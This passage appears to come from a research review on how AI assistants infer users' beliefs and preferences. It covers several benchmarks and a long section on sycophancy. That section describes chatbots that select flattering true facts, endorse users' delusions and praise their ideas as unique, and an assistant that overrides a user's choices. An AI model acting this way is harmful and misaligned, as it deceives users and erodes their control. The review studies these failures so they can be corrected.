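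Varying the forgetting rate produces several recognisable kinds of behaviour. With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the right exit. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, the user looks at the object for longer. At 0.7, the user sometimes turns back to check again, and at 1 the user guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to dismiss turning back as a random mistake, but it makes sense for someone who has forgotten the object.

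To infer the forgetting rate and the user's current belief together, the assistant uses a method called nested particle filtering:

1. It keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each one, a collection of memories that the user might have.
2. After each step, it simulates which memories would have survived.
3. It works out what a user with those memories would believe, and how likely that user would be to act as the real one did.
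4. It gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the observed action more likely.

The average error in the estimated rate had fallen 90% by step 45 and 95% by step 78. Early on, different rates could explain the same actions. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant at first placed most of the probability near 0.4 and 0.6, and only later settled on 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant stay silent, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest an action. The assistant received the same reward as the user for reaching the right exit, minus a small penalty for a reminder or a larger one for a suggestion. It learned to leave users with good memories alone and to help moderately forgetful users just before they had to choose an exit, often with a reminder. For users with forgetting rates of 0.9 or more, it mostly suggested the action, because they would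 forget a reminder almost immediately.

The users were all simulated and always trusted a reminder. The assistant also knew where the right exit was, so it only had to infer what the user remembered and believed. This is easier than the savings problem, where the goal is also unknown.

### How well current systems do

Ruan and colleagues built BASIS to test whether language models use what they can infer about a user's beliefs. Its 390 cases cover programming, personal preferences, culture and education, and in each one a user makes a request based on a false belief. In one case, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were stock concentrate. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix, while GPT-5 explained that the paste should not go into the pot.

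Ruan and colleagues describe the inference with Bayes' rule, but the models receive only text and do not have to compute probabilities. In one condition, the researchers asked a model just to answer the request, and used separate calls to ask it about the user's beliefs and background. In another, they used a single prompt to tell it to infer these and use them in its answer. The table gives rounded scores for solution quality, averaged over the four areas.

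| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer beliefs and use them | Told the same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Models can often identify a belief without acting on it. On the programming cases, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 57 when asked directly to describe the user's belief, but its solutions scored only 24 when it was simply asked to help. Telling it to infer the belief raised the solution score to 39. More reasoning in general doesn't explain the improvement. Across the four areas, the same model averaged 26 when told to think step by step and 37 when told to consider the user's beliefs and background. Giving models beliefs and backgrounds from other cases made their solutions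 worse on average.

The largest gains came from the earlier conversation, but that conversation also contained evidence about the problem itself, so better inference about the user explains only part of the gains. Language models wrote the cases and scored the answers, although human experts agreed with the solution scores 83% of the time in a sample of 300. A more serious limitation is that every case contains a false belief, so a model that always suspected the user of being mistaken could do well on BASIS and still be a poor assistant to a programmer who is right that a package is missing.

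*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tests for unnecessary help. A robot watches people in a simulated home and must correct a false belief only when it prevents someone from finishing a task. In one episode, an apple is in the refrigerator, but David thinks it is somewhere else. The robot should stay silent until he looks for the apple and can't find it, and then bring it to him.

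Existing models mostly did nothing. The best of them intervened at the right time in only 12% of the episodes that required help. GPT-5.4, an earlier model than the one in BASIS, did so in 11% and completed 3.8% of the tasks. Silence scores ranged from 87% to 100%, but one model got its perfect score by staying silent in every episode. MindClaw, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed for the test, intervened correctly in about 36% of the episodes that required help, almost never intervened when it shouldn't, and completed 14% of the tasks. It keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. Without that table, it completed no tasks.

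### Beliefs about the assistant

Users can also be wrong about what the assistant knows. Someone may not mention a planned house purchase because they assume their bank's assistant already knows about it. To notice this, the assistant needs second-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what the user thinks the assistant knows.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested such an assistant with people who taught it a rule for sorting cards. For example, a rule might put red cards in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. Teachers tend to keep showing typical examples, such as red and blue cards, and forget to rule out other explanations, such as a rule about shape. They may then think the learner has understood before it has.

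The learner kept a probability distribution over the possible rules and over models of the teacher with different biases. When the teacher seemed to be mistaken about what the learner knew, the learner told the teacher. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to be teaching a rule about shape, but that it had not yet ruled out one about how the shapes were filled in. Otherwise it reported how sure it was about part of the rule.

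Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the results for 30, each of whom taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners also sometimes made two statements at once, so that any difference would not come merely from saying more. After the corrective statements, people chose significantly more informative cards than after pairs of ordinary statements. They also rated this learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that the learner understood them, and the sessions were not significantly shorter. The task was simple, and many participants said the learners were equally easy to teach.

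A larger study supports the general idea, but only for users who try to infer what the AI is aiming for. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, had people and an AI partner move around a grid and try to reach matching goals without speaking. Among 400 people assigned to five kinds of partner, those whose partner modelled their beliefs about its goal did best. In simulations, this partner scored 0.77 with users who tried to infer its goal, compared with 0.66 for a partner that modelled only users' behaviour. With users who did not try to infer its goal, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the partner that modelled only behaviour.

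### When a correction oversteps

MindHelper's rule of correcting only beliefs that get in the way is sensible when mistakes are harmless and obvious. David soon discovers that the apple isn't where he thought, and a robot that corrected every harmless error would teach him to ignore it. But the rule would miss a user's false belief that a share fund is safe, because the belief doesn't stop them from buying the fund, and they may learn of the mistake only after losing money. The assistant should therefore compare the harm that a belief could lead to with the burden of hearing a correction. In the savings example, explaining the risk raises the average value by about 6.7 compared with simply handing over the fund, so it is worthwhile unless the burden on the user is greater than that. Going along with the request can also make the user more confident in the false belief.

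An assistant can correct a user's belief without refusing the request. About 58% of the people who ask for the fund wrongly think it is safe over a year, but most of them are saving for the long term and would still want it after learning the truth. If the assistant quietly steered everyone to the account, four users in five would get a utility of 3 instead of 10. Telling users the fact and then doing what they decide respects their right to choose and has higher expected utility. The assistant should treat the programmer the same way, because switching environments without saying so fixes the error but leaves the programmer likely to repeat it.

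The reminders and suggested actions that Zhu and colleagues studied also differ in how much they leave to the user. A reminder restores something the user once knew and lets them draw their own conclusion, while a user who follows a suggested action has to trust the assistant. The assistant in their study chose between the two based only on cost and likely success. A designer who values the user's independence would have to count its loss as a cost, or the assistant will suggest actions whenever they work better than reminders.

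The hardest cases are those where an apparent bias may be part of what the user wants. In the day-trip test, a refusal to consider places more than 500 metres away was defined as a bias, but a real visitor might enjoy a compact route. Observation alone cannot always distinguish a bias from a goal. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could suggest a distant museum, and the visitor could decline. They also tested a version that could add the museum itself, bypassing the user's resistance. This version needed 8 interactions instead of 18 to overtake the assistants that mainly planned the trip themselves, but users lost the power to stop a bad change. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could also help an assistant exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

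## How can an assistant mislead even a rational user?

An assistant can use information about a user's beliefs to select the fact the user would most like to hear, instead of the one that would correct a mistake. This is a form of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the evidence. Two papers from 2026 describe how even users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can become confident of something false.

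*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of first using a chatbot for office work, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Chandra and colleagues call this delusional spiralling and built a model to test whether sycophancy could cause it.

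### The delusional-spiralling model

The model concerns a single statement, which is either true or false. In the savings example, it could be the true statement that a share fund can lose much of its value within a year. The user starts out 50% sure of it. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that the fund is safe says so 70% of the time.
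2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives the report that most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

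The sycophantic chatbot has no view of its own to promote. It only supports whatever the user said last.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who trusts the chatbot reaches that point after hearing twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones. ("Misleading" here means pointing away from the truth. The fact itself may be true.)

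The simulations covered two kinds of user and two kinds of chatbot, one that could invent facts and one that could only choose between true ones. Unaware users assumed every report was a true fact picked at random. Aware users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it does so, and they began by treating every value of π as equally likely. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the rate for a fully impartial chatbot.

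| | Unaware user | Aware user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Higher even at π = 0.1, and 50% at π = 1 | Slightly higher for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Lower than with invented facts, but still higher than impartial at π = 0.1 | Slightly higher from π = 0.2 upwards |

According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the charts in the two columns have very different scales, running up to 60% for unaware users and only 1.5% for aware ones. An impartial chatbot also misleads a few people by bad luck. With these settings, the chance of ever hearing twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

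Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, to separate the effect of agreement from that of invention. It caused spirals too, but for unaware users it caused fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. Sycophantic inventions follow the user's opinion, so an early error makes later errors in the same direction more likely, while random inventions push the user in both directions.

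### Why true facts are enough

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still support a false opinion unless both of its facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time. If it is always sycophantic, it therefore gives a misleading fact 64% of the time to a user who has just stated the falsehood, but only 16% of the time to one who has just stated the truth.

For an undecided user, these figures average to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. The two chatbots differ once the user begins to lean one way. When someone is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, the next fact is more likely to mislead than to correct them, and they can reach that point after hearing just three more misleading facts than accurate ones. If the conversation continues indefinitely, about 15% of users eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, roughly twenty times as many as with an impartial chatbot.

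These users are wrong about how the chatbot chose its facts, even though the facts themselves are true. In the savings example, a chatbot could describe the years in which a fund rose and leave out the years in which it fell, while citing a source for every figure and passing any fact check. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore proposes a definition of sycophancy that doesn't depend on factual error. Under this definition, the user must reveal a belief or preference, the system must move towards it, and the answer must become less honest or independent as a result. Neither warmth alone nor sincere agreement counts as sycophancy.

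The model is much simpler than ordinary life. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people. The simulated users also have no other source of information, though adding one may not be enough to correct them. If a user who is almost sure of the falsehood hears one impartial fact from elsewhere for each fact from an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot, the user still drifts slightly further from the truth on average. Two outside facts per round would be enough to bring them back.

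Enough impartial answers from the chatbot can also correct a misled user. In this model, that requires a sycophancy rate below about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025, although a rate measured on test questions may not hold in long conversations.

### Why awareness reduces the harm without removing it

An aware user estimates both whether the statement is true and how sycophantic the chatbot is (π). If the chatbot agrees with everything they say, they infer that π is high and learn to discount its reports. They stay close to their original 50% belief, which protects them from the falsehood, but they learn little from the conversation. A chatbot that invents facts does the most damage at moderate values of π, when it is informative often enough to seem worth listening to.

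Chatbots that reported only true facts misled aware users more often than chatbots that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that choosing among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. A truthful chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports the user, so it has to report one that doesn't, and that makes it look impartial.

The aware users' low rates follow partly from calibration. If a user's model of the chatbot is correct, then when they become 99% sure of something, they are right at least 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, they can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of π they considered possible. The rate can be higher for some of those values. The large effects in the paper occur only when users reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, so "ideal" in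 its title refers only to how they update their beliefs.

Chandra and colleagues compare the aware user to the judge in a classic economic model called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who revealed everything would win 30% of cases. But the prosecutor could choose a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The test then incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the test works and reasons correctly, but the prosecutor still wins twice as many cases.

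How reassuring the low rates are depends on how many people use chatbots and how closely they resemble the aware user. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They also note that Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral. In studies they cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others found it acceptable or even welcome. Warning users that flattery is possible doesn't ensure that they will discount it by the right amount.

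### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot can have this effect just by illustrating the user's idea with typical examples, even if it doesn't look for the most flattering fact.

Their user has seen some data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, at random according to these probabilities and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and report new data from the world, and with enough data the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead produces an example d₁ from p(d | h\*), the distribution that would hold if h\* were true. The user takes the example for independent evidence and updates:

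p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′. To find the average belief after the update, we weight each possible result by how often its example d₁ occurs. Since the chatbot draws the example from the user's own hypothesis, that frequency is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), summed over the hypotheses the user might have picked. This is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel:

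E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The remaining sum is over all possible examples, and their probabilities under h add to one. After any number of rounds, the average belief in each hypothesis across many users is therefore exactly what it was before the conversation.

Individual users' beliefs can change even when the average belief doesn't. Suppose that each user initially gives the truth a probability of 0.3 and that the chatbot keeps producing examples of whichever hypothesis the user first picked. About 30% of users end up nearly certain of the truth, and the other 70% of something false. The average belief in the truth is still 0.3, but almost everyone is now sure of their answer without having learned anything about the world.

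### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule. The researchers assigned 557 people to five versions of the chatbot. The table shows how many of the 504 who gave a final answer found the rule.

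| Chatbot | Instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Show even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Show sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Show sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the task, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

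People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has no reason to reconsider, although the sequence fits "even numbers" equally well. The disconfirming chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which rules out that guess but still allows "increasing even numbers". Random sequences can rule out several narrow rules at once, which may explain why they helped most even though they didn't depend on what participants had said.

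Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Among the 512 people who gave a final rating, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one, although about 94% of the default chatbot's users were wrong. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, it rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

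The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. In the planned comparison, the number of people who found the rule did not differ significantly between confirming and disconfirming examples (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The default chatbot differed much more clearly from random sequences (p < 0.001), but that analysis was exploratory. The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in either discovery or confidence, and in further tests they were equivalent within fairly wide limits.

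More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused, which would make random sequences look better than they were. But if 16% of the random group also gave no final answer and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would fall only to about 25%, still four times the default rate.

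Other experiments used topics that matter more to people than a five-minute number puzzle. Rathje and colleagues, whose work appears in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, had people discuss political issues such as gun control. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made these participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss a real conflict of their own, and those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

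### What delusional conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong. Some had answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The study excludes logs that showed no sign of delusion. It therefore describes severe cases and can't show how common they are or how they differ from ordinary conversations.

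About half the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved claims that the AI was conscious. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another discussed new findings in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church. One participant took their own life.

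The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with their own. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of sycophancy. That category includes summaries of what the user had said, which can be harmless, but 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots often restated an idea, extended it, and then told the user it was unique. Sometimes they also explained away evidence against it. Most of the chatbots the researchers could identify were GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures may not apply to current models.

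*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis, examined how chatbots and users influenced each other. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement made later ones more likely, with an effect that faded over time. A version in which chatbots only echoed users fitted the logs significantly worse than one in which influence ran both ways. Users' effect on chatbots was stronger but briefer than chatbots' effect on users.

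The strongest influence was the effect of a chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion, while each of the other routes raised the odds of an endorsement by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot lacks this tendency because it responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot might therefore maintain a falsehood to stay consistent with its earlier messages, even if it stopped trying to please the user.

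These results show which messages tended to come before others, but don't prove that one caused another. A user whose condition was worsening for other reasons might have steered the conversation in ways that the model counted as the chatbot's influence. An experiment could settle this, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions in people.

### What the assistant should aim for

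Chandra and colleagues trace sycophancy to training on human feedback, because users often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that users preferred and trusted sycophantic answers, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep them. When an assistant is optimized for user approval, a more accurate model of the user's beliefs can make the outcome worse.

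Suppose someone needs their savings within a year and thinks a share fund is safe over that time. The assistant can truthfully say either that the fund rose last year or that it once lost a third of its value in a year. It correctly predicts that the user will rate the first answer 9 out of 10 and buy the fund, or rate the second 6 out of 10 and choose the savings account. With this same user model, an assistant that maximises ratings gives the first answer, which lowers the user's utility by 30 units, while one that maximises the user's utility gives the second, which raises it by 5.

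The same contrast holds for beliefs. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot chooses the report r that maximises

p_user(H\* | r)

where H\* is the opinion the user has just stated and p_user is the user's probability after hearing the report. An assistant that aimed to inform could use the same prediction but choose the report that maximises

Σ P(H) × log p_user(H | r)

where P(H) is the assistant's own probability that H is true and the sum covers both possibilities. This average is highest when the user's probabilities match the assistant's. If the assistant is 90% sure that the fund can fall sharply and the user is undecided, a fact that raises the user's belief in the risk to 60% scores −0.55, and one that lowers it to 40% scores −0.88. The assistant mentions the risk whichever opinion the user has just expressed.

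Rewarding accurate beliefs is not sufficient either. This assistant, which is 90% sure itself, would keep choosing alarming facts until the user was too, even if those facts were unrepresentative. The user's belief would be reasonable, but the user would be misled about how well supported it was. If the assistant were 90% sure of something false, it would lead the user to the same error. A designer also needs to require that the evidence be true and representative, and that the assistant disclose how uncertain it is. In the number puzzle, random sequences provided true and representative evidence without any model of what participants believed.

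Accuracy is also harder to measure than approval. A user can rate an answer immediately but may not learn for years, if ever, whether it improved their beliefs. Developers can check accuracy on questions with known answers, as Batista and Griffiths did, but much of the advice people seek can't be checked this way. Batista and Griffiths also note that following the user's idea is often right in creative work. They distinguish between training a system to share people's values and training it to share their views, and argue that current methods encourage both.

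An assistance game does not reward flattery in itself. Flattery can still be a problem if the assistant learns about the user's goal from approval and assumes that a satisfied user has been well served. A user who has just bought the wrong fund because the assistant gave them selected facts may be very satisfied. The assistant would then become more confident that it had understood the user's goal, even though its own answer had contributed to the false belief behind that satisfaction. To avoid this, its user model must allow for approval based on false beliefs, including those the assistant encouraged.

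## Do current language models reason about users in this way?

A language model needs three abilities to reason like the assistant in the savings example. It must assign sensible probabilities to what the user might want, such as 0.7 for long-term growth. It must update them correctly, to about 0.78 after the user says "I want it to grow". And it must act on them correctly, by recommending the account even though growth is the more likely goal. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so we can't tell from a single score for good advice which one is missing.

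### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March 2025, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had models act as a flight-booking assistant for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then said which flight they preferred, but not why. For each feature, a user could have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gave 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

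The researchers compared the models with an exact Bayesian assistant, which started by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and applied Bayes' rule after each choice. They also asked people to play the assistant for 48 of the users.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
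| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The exact assistant gained 23 percentage points between the first round and the last. Llama 3 70B gained 13, and no other model gained more than 7. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped much.

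The models failed partly because they did not make full use of what they had learned about the user. Qiu and colleagues also asked them to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then used a separate program to work out the best flight from those ratings. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the models for a flight directly.

A language model can start with a good prior about users and still fail to update it. When 500 human participants chose flights for themselves, the unmodified models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. Many people prefer cheaper flights, so a model can predict their choices fairly well without learning anything about the individual. A test that scored only the first recommendation would have missed this failure to update.

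### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on example conversations. One version of each learned from an assistant that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the exact Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The researchers trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and on a simulated web shop with real products. The table gives accuracy in the final round.

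| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
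| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training models on Bayesian guesses worked better than training them on correct answers in every case, although for Qwen the difference in web shopping was only 3 points. After training on the guesses, the models made the same recommendation as the exact Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time. The transfer to shopping is the most useful result, because shoppers' possible preferences are too varied for anyone to write down an exact Bayesian assistant. Models trained directly on shopping data still did better.

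Language models learn more from Bayesian guesses, even wrong ones, than from right answers. Early in a conversation, the right answer depends on facts about the user that the model has not seen, so it is partly random given the conversation so far. The Bayesian guess depends only on evidence the model also has.

The difference matters more when some mistakes do more harm than others. In the savings example, 78% of users who say "I want it to grow" want long-term growth, so the fund is the right product for them. A model trained on correct answers would learn to recommend the fund after this remark, because it would be the answer in 78% of the examples. The Bayesian assistant recommends the account every time, so a model trained on its answers would learn to do the same. The flight task counts all wrong recommendations equally, so it can't show this advantage.

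Models trained on Bayesian guesses again beat those trained on correct answers when tested with the 500 real participants, and they beat the unmodified models in at least some of the three families. They even beat the exact assistant, which did worse with people whose choices did not match their stated preferences.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in this study. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help larger models or models that have already learned to reason in words before answering.

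### Better inferences and worse predictions

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured inference and prediction separately. They tested seven older models, all versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, a model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. It then gave probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. The researchers compared both with the exact Bayesian answer, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

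Llama 3 70B came closest to the exact answer on the user's type, scoring 45 (lower is closer) against 61 for the 3B version. The order reversed on the predicted rating, where the larger model scored 53 and the smaller one 28. Neither could have matched the exact answer, because the models received only each type's average rating for a film, while the exact calculation used the full spread of ratings. But this limitation applied equally to both, so it doesn't explain why the model that identified the user's type more accurately predicted the rating less accurately.

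A simpler test suggests one possible reason. When the models predicted the next flip of a biased coin from earlier flips, the small ones often changed their estimates too little, and the large ones often moved too far towards certainty. An assistant that overreacts in this way could respond to "I want it to grow" by raising the probability of a long-term goal from 0.70 to 0.90 instead of 0.78. The probability would then be above the five-sixths threshold, so the assistant would recommend the fund.

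The same gap appeared in a medical test, in which simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms, played them down or reported them accurately. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 0.8, but their errors about how urgently the patient needed care stayed roughly level throughout. Including the model's own best guess about the patient's style in the question reduced the errors of several larger models, which had not used that guess without a reminder.

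Longer conversations can also weaken updating. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief changes followed Bayes' rule less closely as strategic games went on. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), earlier work found that general-purpose models also weigh evidence differently depending on where it appears in the text. In the savings example, two independent remarks should lead to the same posterior in either order.

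### What recent models do with uncertain preferences

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, October 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with four small open models. In one example, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things. For the assistant, her preference for savoury food is established at first, then uncertain, then out of date.

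The researchers first asked people which kinds of reply they preferred at each stage. When a preference was established, people chose a reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose a reply that asked for information, checked the preference or offered several options 82% of the time. The researchers used these choices to define which strategies were acceptable. They then gave the models two tests on about 25,000 turns of conversation in five languages. In one, the models picked the best of four replies, two of which were acceptable. In the other, they wrote their own. The table gives averages over the eight models.

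| Evidence about the preference | Picked an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply | Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% | 59% |
| Revised | 84% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the highest share of acceptable replies, at 62% for uncertain preferences and 68% for revised ones. When told the right strategy, the models carried it out on 95% of turns, but they had difficulty choosing it unprompted.

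The gap between picking and writing is smaller than it looks, because a random pick is right half the time. A model that knew the right strategy for 65% of the uncertain cases and guessed on the rest would score 82% at picking. That 65% is still well above the 37% for writing.

Prompting did little to close the gap. Giving the model an accurate record of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, and instructions or step-by-step reasoning involved a similar trade-off. The models became more cautious in general, not just where caution was warranted. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that extra reasoning effort did not lead small recent models to ask more questions.

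Dey and colleagues looked for the cause inside the four open models. A simple classifier could identify a preference as established, uncertain or revised from a model's internal activity with about 80% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. But strengthening or removing that signal hardly changed the strategy the model used. They then trained the models with an extra reward when the strategy in their internal activity matched what people prefer for that kind of evidence. This raised the share of acceptable replies from 48% to 65.5%, while the same training without the extra reward raised it to 55.5%.

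This test measures what models do, not whether their probabilities are well calibrated. It also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Suggesting a savoury snack to someone who might now prefer cake does little harm, so acting on the old preference could be the best choice even when the model is properly uncertain. Language models wrote the conversations and did most of the scoring, although their labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

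Developers have released successors to several of these models. There is less evidence on these successors, but it is similar. On BASIS, the test of users' false beliefs described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol was much better at describing a programmer's mistaken belief than at accounting for it when helping the programmer.

### How far a user's opinion moves a model

Talking with someone can bias a model in that person's favour. Samanta and colleagues gave models accounts of social conflicts from an internet forum, either as plain text or through a conversation with a simulated version of the poster. The facts were the same, but in conversation the models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. Larger models corrected much of this bias as more facts emerged.

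A model can reasonably move some way towards a user's opinion, because the user may know something it doesn't. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate reasonable movement from sycophancy. They ask a model how probable an outcome X is, how probable it is given some evidence E, and how probable E would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives P\*(X | E), the probability the model should have reached from its own figures. The difference between this and the model's stated P(X | E) is its Bayesian error. The calculation doesn't require a known correct answer, so it works for moral questions as well as factual ones.

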